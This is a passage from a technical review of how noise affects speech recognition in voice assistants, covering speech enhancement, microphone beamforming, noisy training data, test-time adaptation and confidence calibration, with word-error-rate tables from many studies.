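Training an enhancer for human listening does not necessarily help people understand more words. In *Too Good to Be True*, De Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann (2026) asked 20 people to transcribe speech at an SNR of −2.5 to 10 dB, before and after processing by five enhancers. Seven recognisers transcribed the same recordings. The table gives word error rates for the people and four of the recognisers, with each recording's rate capped at 100%.

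| Who or what transcribed | Noisy recording | Best enhancer | Worst enhancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuartzNet | 41.8% | 27.3% | 40.3% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 29.8% | 18.9% | 31.5% |
| People | 14.4% | 18.8% | 31.0% |
| Whisper Large v3 Turbo | 5.9% | 8.6% | 22.1% |
| Parakeet | 5.0% | 10.2% | 26.6% |

Cleaning the sound first usually helped QuartzNet and wav2vec 2.0, which recognize noisy speech poorly. But every enhancer tested made recognition worse for Whisper, Parakeet and human listeners. The test used only 30 speech recordings, but these losses were large and consistent.

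People made the most errors with SGMSE+, the enhancer that also scored highest on one automatic measure of sound quality. SGMSE+ generates new speech from the noisy recording, and such systems can replace one speech sound with another that is just as clear. A developer who chooses an enhancer by how clean its output sounds could therefore choose the worst one for an assistant.

A larger, more general cleaning model may also make recognition worse. Islam, Nahar and Hamid (2026), in *When Audio Separation Hurts Zero-Shot ASR*, processed noisy English recordings with SAM-Audio, which isolates a sound that the user describes in words. The word error rate (WER) of Whisper base rose from 10.5% to 21.7%. This evidence is weaker, because Whisper large-v3 had a WER above 100% on the same recordings without any processing, which suggests a fault in the test.

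### When enhancement helps

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Intelligibility-Guided Observation Addition for Noisy ASR*, show how much an enhancer's results depend on whether the noise resembles its training data. They tested one enhancer on recordings from the collection it had trained on, but with new speakers and noises, and on real recordings from buses, cafés, streets and pedestrian areas. "Mixed" means they put some of the original sound back.

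| Recogniser | Similar recordings: noisy / enhanced / mixed | Real places: noisy / enhanced / mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper large | 3.1% / 2.3% / 2.2% | 6.5% / 15.8% / 5.9% |
| Parakeet | 2.2% / 1.5% / 1.4% | 6.2% / 14.7% / 5.6% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 11.4% / 8.1% / 7.6% | 42.2% / 30.9% / 24.0% |

On similar recordings, enhancement helped all three recognisers, even the strong ones. On recordings from real places, it more than doubled the error rates of Whisper and Parakeet. It still helped wav2vec 2.0, which made so many errors in noise that reducing the noise helped more than the artefacts from enhancement hurt.

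Better-matched training can prevent most of this harm. In *Parallel Time-Band Mixing with Learned Observation-Adding for Robust ASR Front-Ends*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small enhancer separately for each test collection, using varied noise at −5 to 20 dB. On real recordings from the public collection that Li and colleagues also used, Whisper Large had a WER of 6.7% without enhancement, 6.6% with it and 6.2% when the enhancer also mixed in some of the original sound. The enhancers in the two studies differ in design as well as training data, so training may not explain the whole difference in results.

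The benefit also shrinks as recognisers improve. With mixing, the same enhancer lowered the WER of Whisper Tiny from 35.0% to 26.1%, but lowered that of Whisper Large by less than half a percentage point. Adapting the recogniser can also reduce the benefit. In *Objective and Subjective Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Speech Enhancement for Dysarthric Speech* (2025), enhancement helped an unadapted recogniser with speech affected by a motor disorder, but it generally brought no further gain once the recogniser had been trained on such speech.

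### Putting some of the original sound back

The mixing step is a weighted average of the two signals:

mixed = w × original + (1 − w) × enhanced

Suppose an enhancer keeps all the speech and removes all the noise, but adds artefacts. Mixing its output equally with the original signal (w = 0.5) keeps the speech at full strength and halves the amplitude of the noise and the artefacts, which cuts the power of each to a quarter. The SNR is then 6 dB better than in the original, and the artefacts are 6 dB weaker than in the enhanced version. In *Rethinking Processing Distortions*, mixing the two signals in roughly equal parts gave fewer errors than either signal alone.

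The best weight varies from one recording to another. Li and colleagues have the recogniser transcribe both versions and use its confidence in each to set the weight:

w = confidence in original ÷ (confidence in original + confidence in enhanced)

Choosing the version with the higher confidence gave Whisper a WER of 7.6% on recordings from real places, worse than leaving the sound alone. Parakeet's confidence was higher for the worse version in 240 of 2,640 real and simulated recordings. In those cases, choosing by confidence discards the better version, whereas a mixture keeps part of it.

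Mixing does not always improve recognition. A second enhancer, Demucs, raised Whisper's WER in real places from 6.5% to 29.7%, and mixing brought it back down to 6.6%, slightly worse than with no enhancement. Demucs processes sound as it arrives, which a live assistant must do, while the first enhancer needs the whole recording. The confidence method runs the recogniser three times, on the original, the enhanced version and the mixture, so the user may wait longer for an answer.

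### Training the enhancer with the recogniser

Joint training teaches the enhancer to reduce transcription errors, whereas ordinary training teaches it to make noisy speech resemble a clean recording. The recogniser transcribes the enhanced sound, and the training procedure traces the transcription errors back through the recogniser to adjust the enhancer. The enhancer then learns to keep the parts of the sound that help the recogniser transcribe speech correctly, even if some noise remains.

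Iwamoto, Ochiai and colleagues (2023), in *How does end-to-end speech recognition training impact speech enhancement artifacts?*, compared several ways of doing this on real recordings from the same collection. They used two recognisers, one with standard sound features and one with features from WavLM, a large network trained on a huge amount of unlabelled speech.

| Treatment | WER, standard features | WER, WavLM features |
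|---|---|---|
| No enhancement | 16.4% | 4.8% |
| Enhancer trained separately | 27.1% | 9.4% |
| Recogniser retrained on enhanced speech | 19.2% | 8.8% |
| Enhancer retrained on the recogniser's errors | 15.1% | 3.9% |
| Both retrained | 15.1% | 3.8% |
| Separate enhancer, original sound mixed in | 15.8% | 4.3% |

Retraining the enhancer repaired the damage, but retraining only the recogniser did not. On simulated recordings, where the researchers could measure each kind of error, the retrained enhancer left more noise but produced fewer artefacts. This agrees with the earlier finding that artefacts do more harm than leftover noise.

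Mixing the cleaned sound with the original, using 60% original sound, achieved about half of the improvement for WavLM without retraining. This is useful to a developer who rents a recogniser from another company and cannot trace errors back through it to train an enhancer. A jointly trained enhancer may also need retraining if the developer changes recognisers.

Another way to avoid artefacts is never to rebuild a sound wave. Some recognisers first convert speech into tokens, each standing for one of a fixed set of sound types. In *Frontend Token Enhancement for Token-Based Speech Recognition*, Ashihara, Horiguchi and colleagues (2026) trained a network to take noisy speech and produce the tokens that clean speech would have given. On real noisy recordings, this lowered WER from 13.5% to 6.5%, while two conventional enhancers gave 12.4% and 19.3%. The network has more than 300 million parameters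 and was trained on noisy speech, so part of its advantage may come from that training rather than from the use of tokens.

### Why several microphones are different

A second microphone adds information, which single-microphone enhancement does not. The simplest way to use several microphones is delay-and-sum. If one microphone is 7 centimetres further from the user than another, the voice reaches it about 0.2 milliseconds later. The device shifts the signals so that the voice lines up, then averages them.

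The voice is the same in all the shifted signals, so averaging leaves it unchanged. If the noise at each microphone has power P and is unrelated to the noise at the others, the sum of seven noises has power 7P. Dividing the amplitude by seven divides the power by 49, which leaves P ÷ 7. The SNR therefore rises by:

10 × log₁₀ 7 ≈ 8.5 dB

Miles and colleagues measured a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.4 dB in a living room with a television. Delay-and-sum could raise this to 8.9 dB at most, and only if the noise at each microphone is unrelated to the noise at the others. It hardly weakens a 100-hertz hum, whose wavelength of more than 3 metres makes it nearly identical at every microphone.

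Noise that is related across microphones can still be removable if it comes from one direction. With two microphones, a device can line up the television's sound instead of the user's voice and subtract one signal from the other. The television cancels, while a voice from another direction partly remains. Beamforming is the general name for combining microphones to favour one direction. A common type, the minimum variance distortionless response (MVDR) beamformer, chooses a weight for each microphone at each frequency:

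minimise wᴴΦw, subject to wᴴd = 1

Here w is the list of weights, Φ describes the noise's strength at each microphone and its correlation between microphones, d describes how the user's voice arrives, and ᴴ marks the conjugate transpose. The condition keeps the voice unchanged while the weights reduce everything else. Against a single loud source in a room with little echo, this can gain more than 8.5 dB. In a tiled kitchen, reflections bring the same noise from many directions, and the device cannot cancel them all.

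Beamforming also produces fewer artefacts. Iwamoto and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that its output is only a weighted combination of filtered microphone signals, so it still sounds like speech with some noise, which recognisers are trained on. They added that gains from single-microphone enhancement are much smaller than those from a microphone array.

### Separating people who talk at once

A beamformer needs to know which sound belongs to the user. Guided source separation, which every team in CHiME-7 and CHiME-8 used, works this out from the recording itself. Cornell and colleagues describe the procedure:

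1. Diarization estimates who spoke when.
2. For each utterance, the method takes the sound from all the selected microphones, often with tens of seconds of context on either side.
3. It fits a statistical model of how each person's voice reaches the microphones. The speaking times tell the model which voices can be present at each moment.
4. The model estimates how much of each time-frequency cell belongs to the wanted speaker.
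5. An MVDR beamformer uses those estimates to calculate its weights.

The estimates in step 4 form a mask, as in single-microphone enhancement, but here the mask's main use is to aim the beamformer. The method fits a new model to each utterance, so it needs no training data and avoids any mismatch between training noise and real noise.

Every team used this method, which suggests that it is valuable but also means that the competition results do not show how much it reduced errors. Two teams added neural networks to it. STCON, the CHiME-8 winner, found that its network helped only after being trained on the recogniser's errors, which fits the results on joint training. STCON also tried a different type of neural separator, but it tended to mix up speakers in fast, noisy conversation.

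The separated speech still contained traces of other voices. The organisers found it crucial to train the recogniser on such speech, so the low error rates came from both cleaning the sound and adapting the recogniser. The method also often uses tens of seconds of later sound, which a voice assistant cannot wait for.

### A trial with smart glasses

Smart glasses have an advantage over a device on a shelf because the user's mouth is always close and in the same direction. The main problem is "side-talk", speech from people nearby. Yang, Huang and colleagues at Meta worked on this with five-microphone Ray-Ban glasses in *Multi-Channel Differential ASR for Robust Wearer Speech Recognition on Smart Glasses* (2025).

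In smart glasses, the speech recogniser usually receives only the output of a beamformer aimed at the wearer's mouth. Yang and colleagues added two inputs: the raw signal from the microphone nearest the mouth, and the output of a small network that estimates whether the wearer, a bystander or nobody is speaking. They put the glasses on an artificial head that played the wearer's speech, and played a bystander's speech from 72 positions between 0.5 and 2 metres away.

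| System | WER, wearer alone | WER, with side-talk |
|---|---|---|
| Beamformer only, trained without side-talk | 6.3% | 27.3% |
| Beamformer only, trained with side-talk | 7.2% | 7.4% |
| All three inputs, trained with side-talk | 6.3% | 6.3% |

The extra inputs reduced WER with side-talk by an average of 14.4% compared with the beamformer trained on the same data. The largest reduction was 18.0%, from 7.6% to 6.3%, when the bystander spoke first and the two voices overlapped by half. Training on side-talk helped much more, cutting the beamformer system's average WER from 27.3% to 7.4%.

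The extra inputs were almost as useful when nobody else was talking, with a relative reduction of about 13%. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from capturing the wearer's voice better rather than from rejecting bystanders. The test had no traffic or café noise, and the researchers recorded the two voices separately before mixing them, so the results do not show how the glasses would perform on a busy street.

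A competition entry for a different pair of glasses had a larger gain. Huang, Zhang and colleagues, in *The FOSAFER System for the CHiME-8 MMCSG Challenge*, used beamformers aimed in several fixed directions and gave all their outputs to the recogniser. Averaged over three delay settings, the error rate for the wearer's words was 10.0%, compared with 15.7% for the organisers' system. But the team also trained on about 1,000 hours of simulated conversation, so this comparison does not show how much of the gain came from the beamformers.

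### Removing the device's own playback

Echo cancellation is an easier problem than removing a television's sound, because the device has a copy of what it is playing. The copy differs from what reaches the microphone, since the loudspeaker, the case and the room all change the sound on the way. The device therefore estimates this path, applies it to the copy and subtracts the result:

cleaned signal = microphone signal − (ĥ ∗ playback)

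Here ĥ is the estimated path, and ∗ is convolution, as in the formula for room sound. The device keeps updating ĥ because the path changes when somebody moves or opens a door.

Small errors in the estimate matter when the music is loud. If the predicted playback is wrong by 10% in amplitude, 1% of its power remains, a reduction of 20 dB. Music that was 15 dB stronger than the user's voice at the microphone is then 5 dB weaker, which is still adverse on Saini and colleagues' scale. A loudspeaker that distorts at high volume makes this worse by adding sounds that are not in the copy. The user's voice can also disturb the estimate if the device updates it while the user is speaking.

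Neural networks can remove some of the echo that subtraction leaves behind. Islam and colleagues cite work in which neural echo cancellation lowered WER by up to 57% compared with conventional signal processing. This is a best case and compares two kinds of canceller, so it does not show how many errors echo cancellation prevents in total. A manufacturer could measure that by running ETSI's test with music playing, with the canceller on and then off.

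## Trials of training and adapting the recogniser for noise

Besides enhancing the sound, developers can change the recogniser to handle noise better, either by training it on noisy speech before release or by having it adjust itself to each recording in use.

### Many noisy copies of each sentence

Recording and transcribing speech in many real homes is very expensive, so developers usually make noisy training data from clean recordings, a practice called multi-condition training. Haeb-Umbach and colleagues describe the usual method, which uses clean speech, recordings of noise and the impulse responses of rooms. For each sentence, software uses an impulse response to add a room's echo and then adds noise, as researchers do when they test recognisers. The transcript stays the same. If "turn off the kitchen light" occurs once in quiet, once over a fan and once across a tiled bathroom, training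 pushes the network to produce the same words from all three.

Training a recogniser on a single noise would fit it to that noise but not to other conditions. After engineers move the two-word device's threshold to 0.8, it gets 18.6% of words wrong beside the fan. The same change would raise its error rate in a quiet room from 2.3% to 17.2%. A recogniser trained on quiet rooms, fans and many other sounds can learn to estimate the noise and interpret the speech accordingly. The variety also makes a customer's kitchen less likely to differ from everything in the training data.

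Damaging the training examples too much can make the results worse. *DASH* (2026) trains a network on pairs of clean and degraded copies of the same speech. It got its best results by hiding parts of the sound and adding noise at 5 to 15 dB. Adding reverberation as well made the results slightly worse. However, the test recordings were audiobooks, so this does not show that a recogniser for echoing kitchens should train without echo.

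### Google Home's simulated rooms

Before Google released its Home speaker, it could not easily collect enough speech recorded in the way customers would use the device. *Generation of large-scale simulated utterances in virtual rooms to train deep-neural networks* (Kim, Misra and colleagues, 2017) describes how the team instead simulated about three million room configurations. Each had up to three noise sources and an RT60 of up to 0.9 seconds. The SNR ranged from 0 to 30 dB and averaged 12 dB across the configurations. The team chose wide ranges and spent little effort tuning them.

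The training data consisted of 22 million transcribed utterances, or about 18,000 hours. The software chose a new room and new noise each time it reused an utterance, so the network almost never received the same example twice.

The researchers then re-recorded about 15 hours of voice-search queries through real devices in a room resembling a living room. They compared the new network with one trained on the original, fairly clean speech. The table gives word error rates for one of the devices, and the last column shows how much of the increase in errors the simulated training removed.

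| Test | Trained on original speech | Trained in simulated rooms | Degradation removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original recordings | 12.0% | 12.0% | |
| Device in the room | 56.3% | 22.1% | 77% |
| Device in the room, with noise | 76.0% | 34.8% | 64% |
| Device in the room, several people talking | 79.0% | 44.8% | 51% |

Both networks received the same sound, so the errors that the improved network avoided came from mismatch. These errors made up about three quarters of the degradation in the plain room, close to what Baranger and Maison found for spoken commands. With several people talking, mismatch accounted for only half of the degradation, and the improved network still got almost one word in two wrong.

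The training did not worsen recognition of the original recordings. *A Study on Data Augmentation of Reverberant Speech*, from the same year, even reports that training on simulated far-field speech improved recognition of speech close to the microphone.

### Hiding parts of the sound

Park, Chan and colleagues (2019), in *SpecAugment*, degraded their training examples without adding noise. They treated each recording's spectrum as a picture and blanked out random blocks of it. Their stronger setting for audiobooks hid up to two bands of frequencies, each up to 27 of the 80 channels wide, and up to two stretches of time. The network had to recognise the words from what was left, much as it must when the noise of a dropped pan covers a syllable.

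On the harder of two audiobook tests, training with masking lowered WER from 12.5% to 6.8%. Networks trained this way did worse on their training examples but better on new recordings, because they could not fit the training set as closely. Masking also increased the benefit of using a larger network and training it for longer, which lowered WER from 9.2% to 7.7% with masking but only from 13.4% to 12.9% without it. Park and colleagues did not test the method in noise.

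### Variety from the internet

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, got variety in their training data from real recordings. They trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of online audio that already had transcripts and came from many speakers, places and microphones. They used neither added noise nor masking for the first release, but added masking for a later version, Large V2.

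Whisper Large V2 and a wav2vec 2.0 model trained on audiobooks both had a WER of 2.7% on clean audiobooks. On 13 other speech datasets, Whisper's WER averaged 12.8% and wav2vec 2.0's averaged 29.3%. Radford and colleagues also added the noise of a crowded pub to audiobooks and compared Whisper with 14 recognisers trained on audiobooks. Many of the 14 were more accurate than Whisper when the noise was very faint, but all were less accurate when the SNR fell below 10 dB.

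### What developers do now

Training sets have grown much larger since Whisper. According to *Qwen3-ASR Technical Report* (2026), the part of Qwen3-ASR that processes sound was initially trained on about 40 million hours of speech with machine-made transcripts, nearly 60 times as much audio as Whisper had.

Other developers rely more on selecting and altering their data. Cohere trained its model on about 500,000 hours of audio, fewer than Whisper was trained on, and added background noise at 0 to 30 dB. Its average WER on the Open ASR Leaderboard was still 2 points lower than Whisper Large v3's. The two models differ in design, so the data may not explain the whole difference. Cohere's model can still hallucinate despite the added noise, so Cohere recommends placing a speech detector in front of it to stop it from turning faint background noise into text.

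In *Mega-ASR*, Xie, Pang and colleagues (2026) further trained Qwen3-ASR on 2.4 million clips of speech degraded in several ways at once. To make the clips, they simulated seven effects, including noise, distance, obstruction and dropouts, and combined two to five at a time into 54 plausible situations, such as distant speech with echo in a church.

The researchers started with milder examples and moved on to harder ones. They discarded clips with a WER above 70%, because these made training unstable. They also found that most errors were single wrong words below a WER of about 30%, but above it the model dropped or invented whole stretches of text. For badly damaged clips, they therefore based the score in the last stage of training mainly on whether the transcript kept the overall sentence.

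The table shows word error rates on NOIZEUS, a small collection of speech with added noise.

| Recogniser | 15 dB | 5 dB | 0 dB |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Transcribe | 2.6% | 20.6% | 62.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.5% | 24.5% | 55.8% |
| Whisper Large v3 | 2.2% | 12.6% | 34.7% |
| Qwen3-ASR | 2.0% | 8.5% | 24.0% |
| Mega-ASR | 0.9% | 6.6% | 19.8% |

Xie and colleagues used NOIZEUS at 0 dB to compare different mixes of mild and severe training examples, so the last column may overstate their model's improvement. But the model's average WER also fell from 8.9% to 7.4% on VOiCES, a collection recorded in real rooms. Targeted training therefore removed some mismatch that remained even after training on 40 million hours of audio.

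The extra training made the model somewhat worse at recognising clean speech, so Xie and colleagues added a small classifier that sends clean recordings to the original Qwen3-ASR and degraded ones to the new version. Average WER across the three noisy collections was 6.76% with the classifier and 6.70% without it. A product that uses this solution has to store both sets of weights and choose the right one for each recording.

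### Which noise helps, and whom it harms

Baranger and Maison trained 40 networks, from 20,000 to 37 million parameters, on each of five versions of the same 25 hours of spoken commands. One version was clean, and another used masking and changes of speed. The other three had vehicle noise, gunshots and explosions, or both, at a random signal-to-noise ratio between −5 and 25 dB. They used the same noise segments and levels across these three versions, so only the kind of noise differed.

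After training with noise, the lowest error rate was 4.8% with the noises used in training, 5.5% with other recordings of the same kinds of noise and 6.1% with noise from an unrelated collection. A developer who tests only with the training noises will therefore overestimate how well the product works.

The next table gives the average change in accuracy across the 40 networks, compared with clean training. Each figure is the sum of the changes on clean and noisy commands, in percentage points.

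| Training | New recordings of the same kinds of noise | Unrelated noise |
|---|---|---|
| Masking and speed changes | +5 | +3 |
| Vehicle noise | +18 | +5 |
| Gunshots and explosions | +11 | −1 |
| Both kinds of noise | +15 | +1 |

Vehicle noise alone gave the largest gains, although Baranger and Maison conclude that combining the noises was best. They base this on a second measure, the gap between clean and noisy accuracy, which was smallest with both kinds of noise when the test noise resembled the training noise. But that gap can also shrink because clean accuracy has fallen. The advantage of vehicle noise alone is only a weak argument against variety, since the researchers had just 19 noise recordings, compared with the millions of simulated rooms at Google. The result does show that adding an unsuitable noise can cancel part of the benefit of a suitable one.

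#### Does accuracy on familiar speech predict accuracy in noise?

Baranger and Maison also found that the networks that did best on clean commands largely did best in noise. Differences in clean accuracy accounted for 71% of the variation in noisy accuracy (R² = 0.71) with clean training and more than 87% with noisy training. With noisy training, a small drop in clean accuracy no longer went with a large drop in noisy accuracy. The relationship was weaker among the least accurate networks, and size was a poor guide to accuracy, since some small networks beat larger ones.

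Clean accuracy was less useful for predicting how well the networks would recognise speakers from other collections. Noisy training also roughly doubled the best error rate on one such collection. The researchers avoided this harm by replacing the ordinary sound features with those of HuBERT, a large network already trained on a great deal of other speech. With both HuBERT and noisy training, the best error rate on the new speakers was 2.0%, lower than with clean training and ordinary features. On unfamiliar noise it was 6.8%, slightly worse than the 6.1% with ordinary features. The harm from noisy training therefore seems to be partly due to the network having learned from too few voices.

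### Adapting to each recording

Nobody can anticipate every kitchen during training. In test-time adaptation, the recogniser adjusts itself to each recording it receives. It has no transcript to learn from, so it cannot measure its errors, but it can measure its own uncertainty. The usual measure is entropy:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the probability that the network assigns to each possible output. The entropy is 1 bit if the network gives "light" and "night" 50% each, and 0.47 bits if it gives them 90% and 10%. The software calculates which small changes to the network would reduce the average entropy over the recording, makes them, and repeats this several times. For the next recording, it starts again from the original network.

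This works for the two-word device if it adapts to a large batch of words, is uncertain only about values close to its threshold, and the fan merely raises every value by 0.8. The values form two groups with a gap between them, and small steps towards lower uncertainty move the threshold from 0 into the gap, which is also where the device makes the fewest errors.

If the fan also adds its random variation, the two groups merge into a single hump centred on 0.8. Small steps now move the threshold away from the hump, below 0, until the device labels almost everything "on", and its confidence rises even though it makes more mistakes.

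#### SUTA-LM

*SUTA-LM* (Huang, Lin and Lee, 2025) studied this risk in a speech recogniser. It combined SUTA, an adaptation method that reduces entropy and a measure of confusion between outputs, with a language model that favours plausible word sequences. The best number of adaptation steps was eight for steady artificial noise, two for recorded talks and one for speakers with a Spanish accent. On the accented speech, the language model alone gave a word error rate of 15.4%, but ten steps of adaptation beforehand raised this to 16.5%. The adapted recogniser had probably given some wrong words such high scores that the language model could no longer correct them.

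SUTA-LM therefore chooses the number of steps for each recording. It picks the step whose transcript the language model rates most likely, from those at which the network's average confidence is above about 95%. It stops early if three further steps bring no improvement.

The tests used ten noises at an SNR of 10 dB and the CHiME-3 dataset, which has speech from cafés, buses, streets and pedestrian areas. The table gives the word error rates.

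| Noise | No adaptation | Language model only | SUTA-LM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutting door | 13.6% | 10.5% | 9.7% |
| Air conditioner | 14.2% | 10.8% | 9.6% |
| Typing | 16.6% | 12.9% | 11.1% |
| Airport announcement | 21.6% | 17.6% | 15.2% |
| Copy machine | 28.5% | 23.8% | 20.2% |
| Vacuum cleaner | 29.5% | 24.7% | 19.4% |
| Munching | 30.6% | 25.9% | 21.2% |
| Babble | 38.1% | 31.6% | 26.9% |
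| Steady artificial noise | 45.1% | 38.9% | 27.0% |
| Neighbours | 81.7% | 65.7% | 63.8% |
| CHiME-3 | 30.0% | 26.7% | 22.4% |

Adaptation helped most with steady artificial noise, where it lowered WER by almost 12 points more than the language model did. With the noise of neighbours, the hardest of the ten noises, it lowered WER by only about 2 points more, and almost two thirds of the words were still wrong.

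These gains depend on starting with a weak recogniser, a small one trained to transcribe using only 960 hours of audiobooks. When Huang and colleagues used a stronger recogniser on six of their test collections, the language model alone gave an average WER of 16.4% and SUTA-LM gave 16.2%. A larger recogniser can also make adaptation unnecessary. In Xie and colleagues' tests, Whisper Large v3 had a WER of 5.7% without adaptation on real recordings from CHiME-4, the successor to CHiME-3.

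### Has scale solved the problem?

Results like this have led some researchers to argue that large models and datasets make special treatment of noise unnecessary. Tabrej and colleagues suggest that the scale and diversity of data can replace carefully prepared training sets. The case is strongest for steady noise. In *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (2026), steady artificial noise at 10 dB had little effect on the overall WER of the models tested. The small recogniser that Huang and colleagues used got 45.1% of words wrong in the same kind and level of noise.

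The size of the model matters as well as the data. In the noisiest simulated rooms, Saini and colleagues measured a WER of 117% for Whisper base and 137% for Whisper tiny, although both score below 10% on clean speech. Compressed versions of larger recognisers also lost more accuracy than most, while large models tended to lose less. Shah and colleagues also found that a model's size mattered more than its hours of training data. This is a problem for makers of phones and speakers, who may have room only for a small model.

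Other evidence suggests that scale has not solved the problem of recognising speech from across a room. Strong reverberation raised WER for some models in the same tests where steady noise did little harm. Radford and colleagues found that Whisper Large V2 had a WER of 16.9% on office meetings recorded with microphones close to the speakers and 36.4% with a distant microphone. The best of the 15 leading systems that Saini and colleagues tested had a WER of 28.4% in the noisiest rooms. A talker who moved around added 1 to 3 points on average. Their leaderboard excludes recognisers that companies offer only as an online service, but two such models got more than half the words wrong at 0 dB in the NOIZEUS results.

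More audio of the same kind may not close this gap. Radford and colleagues trained medium-sized versions of Whisper on different amounts of their data, with these average word error rates:

| Hours of training data | English | Other languages included |
|---|---|---|
| 3,405 | 30.5% | 92.4% |
| 13,621 | 14.4% | 56.6% |
| 54,486 | 10.9% | 36.4% |
| 681,070 | 9.9% | 29.2% |

For English, the last twelvefold increase in data improved results by only 1 point. Radford and colleagues suggest that the models may have been too small or trained too briefly to use all the data, or that adding data alone may have had little further benefit. These averages cover many kinds of recording, so they do not show how the gains in noisy conditions changed with the amount of data.

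The benefits of scale also depend on the language. Radford and colleagues found that word error rate halved for every sixteenfold increase in training audio for a language. At that rate, cutting it from 40% to 10% takes 256 times as much audio, which may not exist for a language with few speakers online. Error rates for Korean and Chinese were higher than their amount of training audio predicted, so an assistant that works in a noisy kitchen in English may not work there in Korean.

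On this evidence, scale has largely dealt with steady, moderate noise in English, but not with distant speech or with noise as loud as the voice. Haeb-Umbach and colleagues reported in 2020 that most studies found simulated training data insufficient for distant speech, even in large amounts. Recognisers have improved greatly since then, and the gains from *Mega-ASR* suggest that training on the right kinds of damaged audio can still remove errors that remain after training on general web audio. When people talk over each other, more training alone does not enable a recogniser with a single microphone to determine whose request to follow.

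## Detecting poor input and deciding whether to act

Some requests stay unclear however well developers train the recogniser, so an assistant also needs to estimate how reliable its input is and decide whether to act on a request or check it with the user first.

### Measuring quality without a clean copy

A device in a kitchen can estimate the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) from pauses in the user's speech, even though it lacks the clean recording that researchers can use for comparison. If the average power is 1 unit when nobody is speaking and 5 units when the user is, the speech contributes about 4 units, and the SNR is 10 × log₁₀(4 ÷ 1) ≈ 6 dB. The estimate is wrong if a pan drops during a word, because the pauses do not contain that noise. It is also wrong if the software mistakes actors' voices on a television for the user's.

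Another approach is to train a network on recordings that people have rated. *DNSMOS* (2020) describes one that predicts listeners' opinion scores, so that developers can rank noise suppressors. *DNSMOS P.835* (2021) extends it to give separate scores for the speech, the background noise and the overall quality. In *TorchAudio-Squim* (2023), Kumar, Tan and colleagues present software that estimates an opinion score and three measures that normally require the clean original recording: PESQ for quality, STOI for intelligibility and SI-SDR for distortion.

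These tools mostly predict how speech sounds to people, which is only loosely related to how many words a recogniser gets wrong. Ogg, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Supervised Speech Quality Assessment (S3QA)*, measured this relationship using Whisper large-v3 as the recogniser. Their own predictor, S3QA, estimates how far a degraded recording is from its clean version in the internal representation of WavLM, a large speech network. The table shows the absolute correlation between each measure and WER, where 1 would mean that the measure ranked the recordings perfectly.

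| Measure | Artificially degraded English | Speech recorded across real rooms |
|---|---|---|
| True SNR | 0.59 | not tested |
| S3QA | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| NISQA, a predictor of opinion scores | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| Squim's opinion score | 0.30 | none reported |

The true SNR, which the researchers knew because they had added the noise, did as well as any of the learned predictors. A device has to estimate the SNR, and that estimate would do somewhat worse.

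Predicting listeners' opinions more accurately would not help much. On a third collection, which people had rated, the correlation between their ratings and WER was only 0.55. NISQA's scores correlated strongly with the ratings (0.87), but their correlation with WER was 0.50, about the same as that of the ratings. A quality score can therefore indicate that a recording is probably difficult, but not whether the recogniser got a particular request right.

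The predictors are also less accurate on audio that differs from their training data. Kumar and colleagues reported correlations of 0.95 to 0.98 between Squim's estimates of the three technical measures and the true values. In *Objective and subjective evaluation of speech enhancement methods in the UDASE task* (2024), the correlations were only 0.20 to 0.30 on simulated party recordings with echo, which differed from Squim's training data. *Towards Real-Time Generative Speech Restoration with Flow-Matching* (2025) similarly cautions that DNSMOS is less reliable for kinds of damage other than the noise it was trained on. A device that cleans its audio should also measure quality before cleaning it, since de Oliveira and colleagues found that quality scores and recognition accuracy ranked enhancers differently.

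### Confidence and calibration

A recogniser also calculates a probability for each piece of text, or token, that it outputs, and developers use this as a confidence score. The scores are calibrated if they match how often the recogniser is right, so that 90% of the tokens with 90% confidence are correct.

Huo, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Identifying and Calibrating Overconfidence in Noisy Speech Recognition*, measured how noise affects calibration in a medium-sized version of Whisper. They mixed 400 sentences with artificial noise that had the spectrum and rhythm of speech, at every whole decibel from +10 to −18 dB. To calculate the expected calibration error, they sorted the tokens into ten groups by confidence, compared each group's average confidence with the share of its tokens that were correct, and averaged the differences, giving larger groups more weight.

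| SNR | Calibration error | Tokens that were wrong with at least 70% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 10 dB | 4.1 points | 5.0% |
| 0 to 5 dB | 3.6 points | 5.0% |
| −5 to 0 dB | 3.8 points | 5.1% |
| −10 to −5 dB | 5.7 points | 8.1% |
| −15 to −10 dB | 11.2 points | 12.7% |
| −18 to −15 dB | 24.0 points | 22.4% |

Word errors began to rise quickly below 0 dB, but Whisper's confidence scores stayed calibrated down to about −5 dB. The scores therefore roughly matched its actual errors at the noise levels that Miles and colleagues measured in an office and a living room. In the food court, at −7.1 dB, they would have begun to be unreliable. These figures are probably somewhat optimistic, because Huo and colleagues left out obvious hallucinations and used no real background sounds.

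A recogniser's confidence scores can be well calibrated and still fail to separate right words from wrong ones. A recogniser that gets 80% of words right and gives every word 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, yet its scores are useless for deciding which words to check. Even in the mildest noise, a threshold that rejected about a quarter of Whisper's correct tokens still accepted about a quarter of the wrong ones.

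Developers can reduce overconfidence with temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw scores by a number T before converting them to probabilities. If the network gives "off" 90% and "on" 10%, the odds are 9 to 1. With T = 2, they become √9 = 3 to 1, and the confidence in "off" falls to 75%. Huo and colleagues trained a small network to find overconfident tokens and choose T for each. Between −18 and −5 dB, this cut the calibration error from 8.6 to 3.6 points. Between −5 and 0 dB, however, the error doubled to 7.6 points, so a correction that helps in extreme noise can worsen calibration when the noise is less extreme.

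Confidence scores can also fail to flag a skipped word, because there is no token to carry a low score. If the user says "don't turn off the light" and the recogniser skips "don't", the resulting "turn off the light" still looks complete.

#### Models that take in audio directly

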